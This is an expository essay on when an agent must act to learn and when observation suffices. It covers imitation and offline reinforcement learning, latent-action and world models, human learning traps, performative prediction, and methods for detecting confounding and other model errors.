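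The gap between the active and passive networks narrowed when the active network made more random moves, which made the data more varied. It also narrowed substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive network's data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half of the data did.

This result is stronger evidence than the carousel that a learner must act, because the two networks received exactly the same data, so a difference in attention cannot explain the gap. But acting helped because it directed the data towards the active network's own errors. The passive network made errors in other places, where it lacked examples, and a teacher who knew those places could in principle have supplied the missing examples. The experiment also does not show that a passive learner would predict the next screen badly, because the networks learned how good each move was, not how the game would unfold.

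Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that this kind of training is unstable on almost any fixed set of data unless designers constrain it strongly. Some methods constrain it by keeping an agent close to the recorded behaviour or by lowering its estimates for moves that are rare in the recordings. Such an agent may miss a good move that nobody tried, but it is less likely to choose a bad one because of a wrong guess.

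### Treating one's own choice as evidence

An agent can also fail after learning its recordings perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The recordings therefore always show the expert finding the prize, and a network trained on them learns to predict a prize with certainty whichever box is opened. When the network chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2.

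As with the coin and the lamp, the recordings contain a hidden common cause, here the location of the prize. Unlike the expert's choice, the network's own choice is not evidence of that location.

The mistake can reinforce itself over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the expert picks machine 3, the odds that it is the best, compared with any one of the others, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3, which still leaves them twice as high as before the pick.

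That conclusion is right when the expert picked the machine. But if the network picked machine 3 itself and treats the choice as the expert's, every failure doubles the odds in favour of the machine that just failed. In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample runs, such a network picked machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. When they removed the network's own choices from the evidence and kept only the results, it picked machine 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three sample runs.

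Ortega and colleagues compare this correction to the brain's efference copy. To train a network to discount its own choices, they have it choose first and then have an expert show the choice the expert would have made at that point. The expert must therefore be present during training. They left open how a network could learn the same thing from recordings alone when those recordings omit something the expert knew. The problem largely disappears if the agent can work out the missing fact from what it sees.

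### Learning to experiment by watching

Two years later, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that recordings can teach an agent how to find out what it does not know. In each round of their task, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a new pattern. An expert first set each variable once and saw what changed. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and set the variable that would best achieve it. A network learned to copy the expert from recordings of many rounds.

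D never influenced E in these recordings, even indirectly, but it was the main influence on E in the test rounds. The network set each variable in turn, as the expert had done, and used the results to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best ones more often than those of several simpler rules, including rules based on correlations.

The network also learned to choose its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each round. The network tested each of those five once and left the others alone, even for combinations that had never appeared in the recordings.

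The agent learned an experimental procedure from the recordings. The recordings could not show whether D influences E in a new round, because the pattern of influence changes every time. Watching the new variables may not show this either, since D and E might rise together only because A drives both. The agent can find out by setting D itself and checking whether E changes. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experiments with a period of watching the variables change on their own, in both training and testing, the networks earned much less. They did even worse with neither experiments nor a watching period.

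The agent needs to act at test time because nobody else experiments on the new pattern for it. Lampinen and colleagues did not test a network that watched someone else set the variables in the same round. Such a network would have received the same information, so the results show only that somebody, not necessarily the learner, must intervene in the new situation.

These recordings also avoid the problem in the prize example. The expert did not know the pattern and set the variables in an order unrelated to it, so the expert's first choices carried no hidden information. The later choices depended on results that the network also received. A learner may therefore gain more from watching a scientist investigate than from watching someone who already knows the answer.

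The network needed varied examples. The original recordings covered 1,277 patterns of influence. When they covered only 428, the network performed worse on new patterns, and with 195 it performed poorly. The task was also far simpler than most real experiments, with only a few variables and two possible settings for each.

### Working out the actions from film

All of these agents had a record of the demonstrator's actions, which most video lacks. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) examines latent actions, a common substitute for that record.

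One network takes two successive frames and produces a short list of numbers, called the latent action. A second network takes the first frame and the latent action, and predicts the second frame. Engineers train both networks together to reduce the difference between the predicted frame and the real one. They usually restrict the list so that it cannot hold a copy of the whole second frame, hoping it will describe only what changed. A third network then learns to predict the latent action from the current frame, and so learns to imitate whoever was recorded. Finally, engineers use a small set of recordings with real commands to train a decoder that translates latent actions into commands.

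The method depends on the action causing most of the change between frames. Suppose a frame has 4,096 pixels, and a robot's step changes 200 of them while the traffic behind it changes 2,000. A short list that describes the traffic will reduce the prediction error more than one that describes the step. Restricting the list makes this worse, because describing the traffic leaves less room to describe the step. This is a neglect error, and more film of the same street would not correct it.

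Nikulin and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking, running and hopping tasks. They played videos behind the moving figures, shook the camera and changed the figures' colours. Under these conditions, the standard method did worse than imitating the few recordings that came with commands.

Several changes improved the latent actions, including using a much longer list and predicting a compact description of the next frame instead of its pixels. A simple formula could then recover the real commands from the latent actions eight times as accurately, but the agents' performance only doubled. Using some real commands while the networks were still learning the latent actions helped more. With commands for 2.5% of the data, performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44% of what an imitator achieved with all the commands. These figures are favourable because the researchers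 also used the real commands to choose the method's settings.

### How little action data is enough

Two systems from 2025 learned the effects of actions even though only a small part of their training data included records of actions. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta trained one of them, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video without actions. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. To act, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses the one that would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. It controlled arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and picked up and moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%.

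V-JEPA 2 was also sensitive to the camera's position. Its commands specified directions relative to the robot's base, but the base was often out of view. When it was, the model could not reliably infer from the image which way a command would move the arm. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well.

Dreamer 4, by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. On one measure of image accuracy, its predictions of the effects of actions scored 85% as high as those of a model given all the actions, and on another they scored equally high. With ten hours of actions, the figures were 53% and 75%.

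So few hours of recorded actions can be enough because video without them already shows how the world can change. The action records only have to show which command produces which change. But those records came from people who had moved robots or played the game in many different ways.

In Dreamer 4's main test, the agent practised inside the model's predictions and did not play the real game during training. It then found diamonds, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in 0.7% of its attempts. No earlier agent had done this from recordings alone, and the result is much better than the yoked Atari players might have led people to expect. But the success rate was low, and errors in the model would have gone uncorrected while the agent practised.

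A network can also learn more from the same records. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, trained robot controllers to predict video as well as choose actions. On a set of simulated household tasks, the controllers succeeded 28.3% of the time when their video predictions could not use the actions, and 36.7% when they also learned to predict what specified actions would do. Yu's proof that predicting a future first adds nothing to copying assumes perfect learning, so this result doesn't contradict it.

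Interaction with a simulator can improve a model further. *OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started with a video model that takes actions as input and trained it on Minecraft. At regular intervals, in each of 32 copies of the game, the program tried eight random actions from the same point and measured the model's prediction error for each action. It then selected examples with easier actions in difficult scenes and harder actions in easy scenes. Selecting the hardest example in every scene had made training unstable.

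The original model scored 0.240 for following the specified actions. Training on randomly sampled actions raised the score to 0.356, and selecting examples by the model's errors raised it to 0.393. The score reached 0.425 when the model also learned to tell apart the results of different actions taken from the same starting point.

The first gain partly reflects learning what Minecraft looks like, because the original model could not produce video in the game's style. The effect of selecting examples is clearer in the rise from 0.356 to 0.393, an improvement of about 10%. But this rise does not show that a model has to select its own examples. To test that, Miao and colleagues would have needed to train a second, yoked model on the examples selected for the first.

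### Language models

A language model that learns only by predicting text is a passive learner, but much of that text describes what happened when people acted. Debugging notes and scientific articles, for example, report what people changed and what happened next, often with an explanation. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about it.

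Researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word, in a text game. The model could change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which property earned a reward. It then had to choose among three objects, each of which stood out in a different one of these properties. Before playing, the model read four worked examples in which only two of the properties were ever the right answer. It could then solve games in which the third property was right, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Without these, it could solve some new games about the two familiar properties but did not extend the method to the third.

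Text can still mislead, as in the prize example, because writers often know things they leave out. A chatbot also predicts each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies. If it treats one of its guesses as something a well-informed person wrote, it can rely on that guess for the rest of the conversation. Ortega and colleagues expect this to matter most when the conversation contains little other evidence about the facts.

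Besides training language models on text, developers now have them attempt tasks, such as repairing a program, and reward the attempts that succeed. The models get feedback on their own actions, so their abilities are poor evidence of what observation alone can teach.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games that come without instructions. The score is for the Standard harness, the software the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning as well as text, and the test lets a model try moves and see what happens. The score therefore does not show how much Astra learned from text, from reinforcement learning, or during the games.

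A clean test would need a model trained only to predict text and video, and a game too new to appear in its training data. The game would assign effects to its keys at random, so the model could not infer them from general knowledge. Researchers would make four copies of the model. The first would learn by playing, and the second would learn from the first copy's data, in the same order. The third would learn from recordings of random key presses, and the fourth from recordings of an expert who knew something the screen did not show.

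Before the last three copies pressed any keys, the researchers would stop all learning and ask every copy what particular keys would do in particular situations, without revealing whether the answers were right. They would work out beforehand which answers each copy's data determined, given what the copies already knew about how such games work.

If the second copy did as well as the first on the questions their shared data could answer, observation would have been enough for those parts of the game. If it did worse, acting would have helped in some way besides supplying data. On questions the data left open, a well-calibrated copy would divide its probability among the possible answers. A confident wrong answer from the fourth copy would suggest that it had mistaken the expert's hidden knowledge for an effect of the keys. The researchers could then let all four copies play and count how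 many moves each needed to correct its remaining errors.

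## When acting speeds learning, and when it keeps an error alive

A learner that chooses its own key presses may need far fewer of them than one that watches random presses, because it can try whatever it is least sure about. But if it holds a false belief, it may avoid the presses that would prove the belief wrong.

### Ten questions or three thousand examples

Suppose the points on a line from 0 to 1 are blue to the left of some boundary and red to the right. A learner wants to locate the boundary to within 0.001.

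A learner that can ask about any point should start in the middle. The answer shows which half contains the boundary, and the next question divides that half in two. After n questions, the boundary lies in an interval of length 1/2ⁿ. After ten, the interval's length is just under 0.001.

Suppose the learner receives points at random, each with its colour, and guesses that the boundary is at the leftmost red point. The guess is off by more than 0.001 only if no example falls within 0.001 to the right of the boundary. Each example misses this stretch with probability 0.999, so n examples all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 examples and 5% for 3,000. A learner that guesses halfway between the nearest blue and red points needs about 1,500 examples to reach the same 5%. To make the answer a thousand times more precise, a learner that chooses which points to ask about needs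 only ten more questions, while one that receives random points needs a thousand times as many examples.

Anyone who reads the ten questions and answers will learn just as much, but the method depends on correct answers. Suppose the boundary is at 0.3, but a faulty first answer puts it above 0.5. The learner then asks only about points above 0.5. Every later answer is correctly "red", so the learner settles on 0.5 with no sign of the error. With 3,000 random examples, the learner would easily notice a single wrong colour.

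In 2008 Rui Castro and colleagues gave people a similar task, in which an egg hatched into a snake or a bird depending on how spiky it was. People who chose which eggs to see located the boundary between snake eggs and bird eggs more accurately than people who saw random eggs, but only when the shape predicted the animal reliably.

### Machines with hidden states

Random examples can be hard to learn from even when they contain enough information. One example is learning how a finite-state machine works. The machine has a limited number of internal states, and its current state affects how it responds to an input. A ticket machine, for instance, responds to the same button differently depending on which buttons were pressed before. The learner sees the inputs and outputs but not the states.

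In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that no efficient method can learn all finite-state machines from random examples, assuming that certain codes are secure. Anyone can encrypt messages with a public-key code, and so can produce any number of encrypted messages paired with their originals. A finite-state machine of manageable size can decrypt the messages if they arrive in a suitable form. An efficient method that could learn from these pairs to predict the machine's output, even slightly better than by guessing, could be used to break the code.

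The causal hierarchy theorem concerns cases where observations don't determine the answer. Here, the examples may determine it, but working it out would take too long.

Dana Angluin had shown in 1987 that the task becomes manageable if the learner can choose the inputs and a teacher corrects its wrong conclusions. Suppose a lamp flashes on every third press of a button. The lamp is dark after one press and after two, but one more press makes it flash only in the second case, so the machine must have been in different states. Angluin's method keeps a table of such tests and treats two histories as leading to the same state until a test separates them. The learner then proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either accepts it or supplies an input for which the proposed machine gives the wrong output. Each correction reveals at least one new state, so the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong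 proposals for a machine with n states.

The teacher matters because some facts are hard to find by experiment. A lock with a six-digit code can be modeled with only eight states, but finding the code by trial could take a million attempts. Watching someone open the lock once would reveal it. Angluin also showed that random examples can replace the teacher if the learner only has to be right about most of the inputs it is likely to meet. The learner then combines experiments with observation.

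Angluin's method restarts the machine before each test, which is rarely possible outside a computer. In 1993 Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire removed this requirement by using sequences of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine ends in.

### How many experiments

A researcher who randomises one variable at a time may need up to N − 1 experiments to learn which of N variables affect which. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case necessary, if each can randomise any number of variables independently. For 16 variables, the researcher needs at most five experiments instead of 15, and for 1,024 variables, 11 instead of 1,023.

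An example with four variables, A to D, shows why so few experiments are enough. One experiment randomises C and D, and another randomises B and D. For any pair of variables, at least one of these experiments randomises one and leaves the other alone, which shows whether the randomised variable affects the other. But both experiments randomise D, which cuts it off from its usual causes, so neither can show what affects D. A third experiment that leaves D alone can show this, bringing the total to three, which is log₂(4) + 1.

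A researcher who can randomise only a few variables at once needs more experiments. With 16 variables and at most four randomised at a time, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives seven experiments. Their results assume no hidden common causes, selection bias or feedback loops. Each experiment may also need many trials, which the formula does not count.

### People who choose and people who watch

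In 2004 David Lagnado and Steven Sloman showed people data about a causal chain, in which one event made a second more likely and the second made a third more likely. People who intervened in the chain identified its structure correctly more often than people who only observed it. Further experiments ruled out the explanation that the interveners had simply received better information. The last experiment suggested that the advantage came from timing, because people who intervene can assume that whatever changes next results from their action. An observer who sees the order of events could use the same cue.

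In *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014), Markant and Gureckis compared people who chose their own examples of two categories with people who received random examples and with yoked participants, who saw examples that someone else had chosen. Choosing helped when a single feature, such as an object's size, determined the category. It did not give the same advantage when the category depended on two features together.

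A likely explanation is that people choose examples to test whatever they suspect. Someone who suspects that size matters will ask about sizes near the supposed boundary. A yoked participant who suspects that angle matters instead learns little from those examples. But if both features matter, a person who tests only simple ideas will choose unhelpful examples.

The yoked comparison is evidence against the view that only the information matters, because both people received the same data. But as with the pairs of Atari players, a teacher who knew the passive learner's errors might have helped that learner just as much. Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, similarly argue that learning from one's own choices is more than a special case of passive learning.

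### The hot stove effect

A cat that has sat on a hot stove may never sit on a stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this example. They proposed that the effect could explain behaviour that researchers usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change.

Suppose one café serves a good lunch 70% of the time and another only 30% of the time. A hundred office workers try both once and return only to a café where they had a good lunch. Thirty of them have a bad lunch at the better café, so they never go back and never discover their mistake. When the 30 who had a good lunch at the worse café go back, 21 of them have a bad one. Return visits correct an opinion that is too high, but people whose opinion is too low don't make them.

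Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias arises even when a learner only samples an option less often after forming a low opinion of it, rather than avoiding it completely. Suppose a first impression is equally likely to be 6 points too high or 6 points too low, and later experiences are accurate. If a person has 11 more experiences after a good impression, their average ends up 6/12 = 0.5 points too high. If they have only two more after a bad impression, it ends up 6/3 = 2 points too low. Averaged across the two cases, their opinion is 0.75 points too low.

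### Good beans that nobody eats

Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested this in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004) with a computer game called BeanFest. Eighty-eight students had to survive on a planet of beans, which varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy and eating a bad one took 10 away. Each turn also used up one unit, so a student who refused every bean would slowly starve. The students learned what a bean did only if they ate it.

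After seeing each of 36 beans three times, the students correctly classified 77% of the bad beans they were tested on, but only 61% of the good ones. They may have done better on bad beans because they paid more attention to bad outcomes, so in a second experiment, half of the 208 participants were also told what each bean they refused would have done. In this group, the difference in accuracy between good and bad beans disappeared. Overall, the two groups learned about equally well, so the extra feedback had more effect on which mistakes people made than on how many.

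Changing the payoffs also changed the bias. When good beans earned 10 points and bad ones lost 2, people tried 73% of the beans. When good beans earned 2 and bad ones lost 10, they tried 63% and showed a larger difference between what they knew of good and bad beans. People also tended to classify unfamiliar beans as bad even if they had received full feedback on the others, so avoidance was not the only source of pessimism.

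### Learning traps

The workers in the café example get stuck through bad luck, but a learner can also get stuck when every outcome is predictable. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, asked 101 people to collect honey from hives whose bees varied in four features. Only bees with a particular combination of two features, such as stripes and six legs, were dangerous. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, and a sting cost 10.

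A person stung a few times by striped bees may conclude that all striped bees are dangerous, avoid them, and never find out that the ones with two legs are friendly. In a final test without feedback, people who had learned only from the hives they harvested made the correct choice 71.5% of the time, while people who had also learned about the hives they avoided scored 81.5%. The first group's choices fitted a rule based on a single feature more closely, so their lower score was not simply due to more guessing.

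Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task to test whether the problem was too little feedback. A simulated learner that received feedback only on the bees it approached fell into the trap, but one that received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees did not. Random examples were a slow way to find a boundary on a line, but here they prevented an error that the learner's own choices would have sustained.

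Avoiding all striped bees can also be a reasonable decision. Half of them are dangerous, so trying one costs an average of 4 cents. Over the game's 64 turns, avoiding them all would mean missing 16 friendly hives, worth 32 cents. A few tries could pay for themselves near the beginning of the game, but not near the end. A learner with a false model can therefore still earn nearly as much as possible.

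People still fell into the trap despite several changes intended to prevent it (Rich and Gureckis, 2018, *The limits of learning*). *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* reports two experiments with 316 people, in which trapped learners rarely noticed when the rule changed. Young children may be less vulnerable. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that they explored more than adults in a task of this kind and learned its true structure better.

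### Watching as a way out

Observation can help a learner whose own actions keep it from discovering an error. Hayes, Young and colleagues, in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, gave 174 adults a similar bee task. After four rounds, about a third had learned the correct rule and about a third had settled on a one-feature rule. Participants then watched another player, who was in fact simulated, choose which hives to harvest, but they did not see what the player earned.

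Nearly 40% of the trapped learners who watched a player using the correct rule discovered it within the next four rounds. Of those who watched a player using the same mistaken rule as they did, 93% kept it. People who already knew the correct rule kept it even after watching someone use a worse one, so they were not just copying. The trapped learners who escaped probably did so because they saw someone approach bees they had been avoiding, and then tried those bees themselves.

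Watching what someone does may be more useful than hearing what they believe. In the simulations of *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (2020), learners who saw one another's actions and results could correct false beliefs that their own experience would have preserved. Learners who told one another their beliefs quickly came to act alike, so they had a narrower range of results to learn from.

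AI agents that keep notes can also preserve their mistakes. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. The model did not change, so the agents could carry knowledge from one hour to the next only in files. The researchers then gave one-hour tasks to these agents and to thirteen others new to the island. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any newcomer's.

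One of the weakest builders had written in its files that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When Cloos and colleagues erased this false claim, the agent's towers became significantly taller. Another agent had recorded that a rock could not be placed, but later tried again from a greater height and succeeded. Both agents had explored freely, but only the second happened to retry an action it had ruled out.

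### Predictions that change what they predict

A learner that only predicts can also influence its own data if people act on its predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying such a model as a causal intervention. People's responses can help make a prediction true or make it false. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can turn out wrong because drivers who hear of a jam may take another road.

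In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for this problem. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it expects to default, and higher interest causes more defaults. If p is the predicted default rate, let the actual rate be

10% + 0.5p

A model trained on loans without the extra interest predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. The bank raises its interest accordingly, and 15% default. Retrained on the new data, the model predicts 15%, and the default rate rises to 17.5%. With further retraining, the predictions and outcomes converge on 20%, because 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would not change it. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if, among other conditions, the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. In this example, predictions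 and defaults would keep rising instead of settling if each additional percentage point in the prediction added more than one point to the default rate.

At 20%, the bank's records contain no sign of a mistake, even though the prediction causes half of the defaults. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

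### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a paper they published in a journal in 2025, describe how this could happen in medicine. A hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and reserves treatment for patients with the best outlook. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

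To put hypothetical numbers on the example, suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Under the new policy, six-month survival stays at 60% for slow-growing tumours and falls to 20% for fast-growing ones.

Researchers often judge such models by discrimination, meaning how well they rank patients. One measure is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, that probability rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model looks better because the patients it ranked lower are now dying more often.

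A calibration test would at first reveal the change, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that changes treatment can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if the change makes no difference to patients. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 20% and be calibrated again. The low prediction would then seem to justify withholding the treatment.

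Falling accuracy can be a good sign for the same reason. If doctors successfully treat everyone a model identifies as at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the model will seem to get worse.

The radiotherapy case is an invented example, and the proofs cover a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Neither shows how often real models cause this kind of harm. The hospital's old records would also help reveal the harm, because survival in one group halved, although other changes in care over the same period could make the drop hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving randomly chosen doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

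### When feedback corrects and when it confirms

Feedback can correct a belief only if the result would probably have been different had the belief been false. By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds in favour of a belief by

P(result | belief true) / P(result | belief false)

The probabilities also depend on what the learner does, which depends partly on what the learner believes. Someone who thinks a dangerous bee is friendly will approach it, and a single sting will refute the belief. But if they think a friendly bee is dangerous, they will avoid it and observe the same thing whether they are right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

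The ratio can also be 1 when a learner receives plenty of feedback. After the faulty first answer about the line, every point above 0.5 is red whether the boundary is at 0.5 or 0.3. Doctors who believe radiotherapy cannot help patients with fast-growing tumours see many untreated patients die, but those patients would die just as often if the belief were false. If the doctors take these deaths as support for their belief, they become more confident without gaining any evidence.

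Avoidance is a failure of positivity in which the learner's own belief creates the gap in the data. A yoked learner who receives only the avoider's data has the same gap, but someone who watches a person with different beliefs may not have it. A system that never acts can also have this problem if people act on its predictions, which is one reason to ask Scientist AI only counterfactual questions.

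When a belief leads people to avoid something, somebody has to try it to get a result that can correct the belief. The learner also has to be able to use that result, which Sperry's frogs could not do. Someone who tries a suspicious bean in a game risks only a few points, but doing the same with real mushrooms would be reckless. When a mistake could be fatal, it is better to learn from people who have already tested the belief, or to test it on something that cannot be harmed.

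## How to find errors that observation has not corrected

The table lists ways to find a model's errors before anyone acts on them, in order of the access they require. Some checks need only recordings, others need access to the model, and the most revealing need somebody to intervene.

| Check | What it requires | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between senses | Recordings from at least two senses | Calibration |
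| Stability across environments | Recordings from several settings | Confounding |
| Negative controls | Records of a pair of things that cannot affect each other | Confounding |
| Worst-case bounds | Recordings that include the actions | Any error too large for a hidden cause to explain |
| Tests of states | The model, and the true rules of its surroundings | Coverage and neglect |
| Changing one thing | Control over the starting state and one variable | Confounding, coverage and neglect |
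| Closed-loop tests | Control over a whole task | All four, if they affect the task |

### Checks that need only recordings

Comparing two sensors that measure the same thing can reveal a calibration error. Suppose someone knocks a robot's camera to one side. The sensors in the robot's joints put its gripper 37 cm from the edge of the table, but the camera puts it at 40 cm. Single readings may be off by a centimetre at random, but these errors mostly cancel over 100 frames, so a constant 3 cm gap indicates a calibration error. The gap doesn't show whether the camera or the joint sensors are wrong, but a third sensor, such as a pressure pad on the table, can if it doesn't share a fault with either of the others. If the camera and the arm are bolted to the same crooked base, their readings may match perfectly and both give the wrong position relative to the table.

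Comparing environments can expose a confounding error. In the flat where a timer turns on the hall lamp and then the boiler, heat follows the lamp every time. In a second flat with the same timer, the tenant also switches the lamp on by hand about as often as the timer does, so heat follows it only half the time. If the lamp caused the heat, heat should follow it about equally often in two similar flats. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) uses differences between settings to look for hidden causes. The check can raise a false alarm if the boilers differ, and it can miss a hidden cause that works the same way everywhere. For example, a demonstrator who presses a button only when his coin lands heads produces the same perfect link between button and lamp in every laboratory, even if the coins have different biases.

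A negative control is a pair of things that cannot affect each other but would be correlated if a suspected hidden cause were at work. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one to study flu vaccination in older people. During the flu season, vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of dying that unvaccinated people had. But before the season, when there was little flu to prevent, they had 0.39 times the risk, so healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated. For a robot, the pair might be the command to close the gripper and the brightness of the ceiling lights. If the two are correlated in the recordings, perhaps because one operator works mornings and another works evenings, the same hidden cause may distort conclusions about the gripper drawn from the recordings.

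*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a valid control must share the hidden causes of the relation under study, and advises researchers to decide beforehand what result they will count as no association. It also warns that a control can show an association because of measurement error alone, and can show none because two biases cancel. One remedy is to use many controls. If 40 drugs that cannot cause a disease appear to multiply its risk by between 0.8 and 1.3, a new drug that appears to multiply it by 1.2 is unremarkable.

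Researchers can also calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce a result by itself. Suppose a trait multiplies the risk of a disease by B and is A times as common in one group as in another. The trait can make the first group's risk at most

AB / (A + B − 1)

times the second's. In the observational studies of hormone therapy, women taking both hormones had 0.66 times the risk of heart disease, so women taking neither had 1/0.66 = 1.52 times the risk of those who did. If A and B are equal, each must be about 2.4 to produce that ratio, because 2.4 × 2.4 / 3.8 = 1.52. Anyone who thinks that differences in wealth, exercise and medical care could together be that strong should distrust the studies. The calculation supplies only the threshold, and people have to judge whether a hidden cause could reach it.

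### Ruling out a prediction whatever the hidden cause

If the recordings include actions, they can rule out some predictions without any judgement about hidden causes. Suppose 70 of 100 patients take a drug and their heart rates then average 100 beats a minute. The other 30 patients' heart rates on the drug are unknown, but assume they would have been between 60 and 140. If all 100 had taken it, the average would have been between 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88 and 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 140 = 112. A simulator that predicts an average of 120 is therefore wrong, however the doctors chose which patients to treat. The econometrician Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

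*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) extended the bounds to sequences of treatments and used them to test Pulse, a program that simulates human physiology, against hospital records of 11,677 patients with sepsis. Each sequence was made up of hourly doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, over at most four hours. The researchers used 583 of the patients to choose which predictions to test and the rest to test them. They checked 721 predicted averages, each against an upper and a lower bound, and found errors in Pulse's predictions for ten of the 14 quantities. Pulse tended to underestimate skin temperature and blood chloride, and to overestimate sodium and glucose.

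Comparing the simulator directly with the records would have misled the researchers. In one case, the simulated and recorded averages were close, but the bounds showed that the simulator was wrong. In another, the averages were further apart, but the bounds did not rule the simulator out. The bounds are narrow when most of the relevant patients received the treatment and wide when few did, so the test misses many errors about rare treatments.

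Checking a model against the bounds also misses the most important confounding errors. The recorded average always lies inside the bounds, as the average of 100 does in the heart-rate example. A model that treats whatever followed the drug as the drug's effect will therefore pass, however badly the doctors' choices distorted the records.

### What no check of recordings can show

Recordings of the demonstrator with the coin look the same whether the button or a hidden circuit controls the lamp. A check that uses only these recordings would therefore flag the model "the button controls the lamp" either in both cases or in neither.

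Cornish and colleagues conclude the same about simulators. Recordings can be used to prove a model wrong about an action, but proving it right requires further assumptions unless everybody in the data took that action.

Each check that can detect a purely confounded model requires an extra assumption. Comparing environments works only if the true effect is the same in all of them. A negative control works only if its two variables share the hidden cause and do not affect each other. The calculation with A and B supports a conclusion only if we assume a limit on how strong hidden causes are likely to be.

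### Testing whether a model merges and separates states correctly

Researchers with access to a model can check whether its predictions are consistent with one another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for journeys through Manhattan, based on where taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. Each example consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, with no map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

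The turn each of the three networks rated most likely was legal almost every time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But legal turns are weak evidence of an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

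They therefore tested longer sequences. The directions form a finite-state machine whose state is the current intersection and the destination. Two routes that lead to the same state have the same legal continuations. The compression test takes two such routes and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives each of its turns a probability above 1%.

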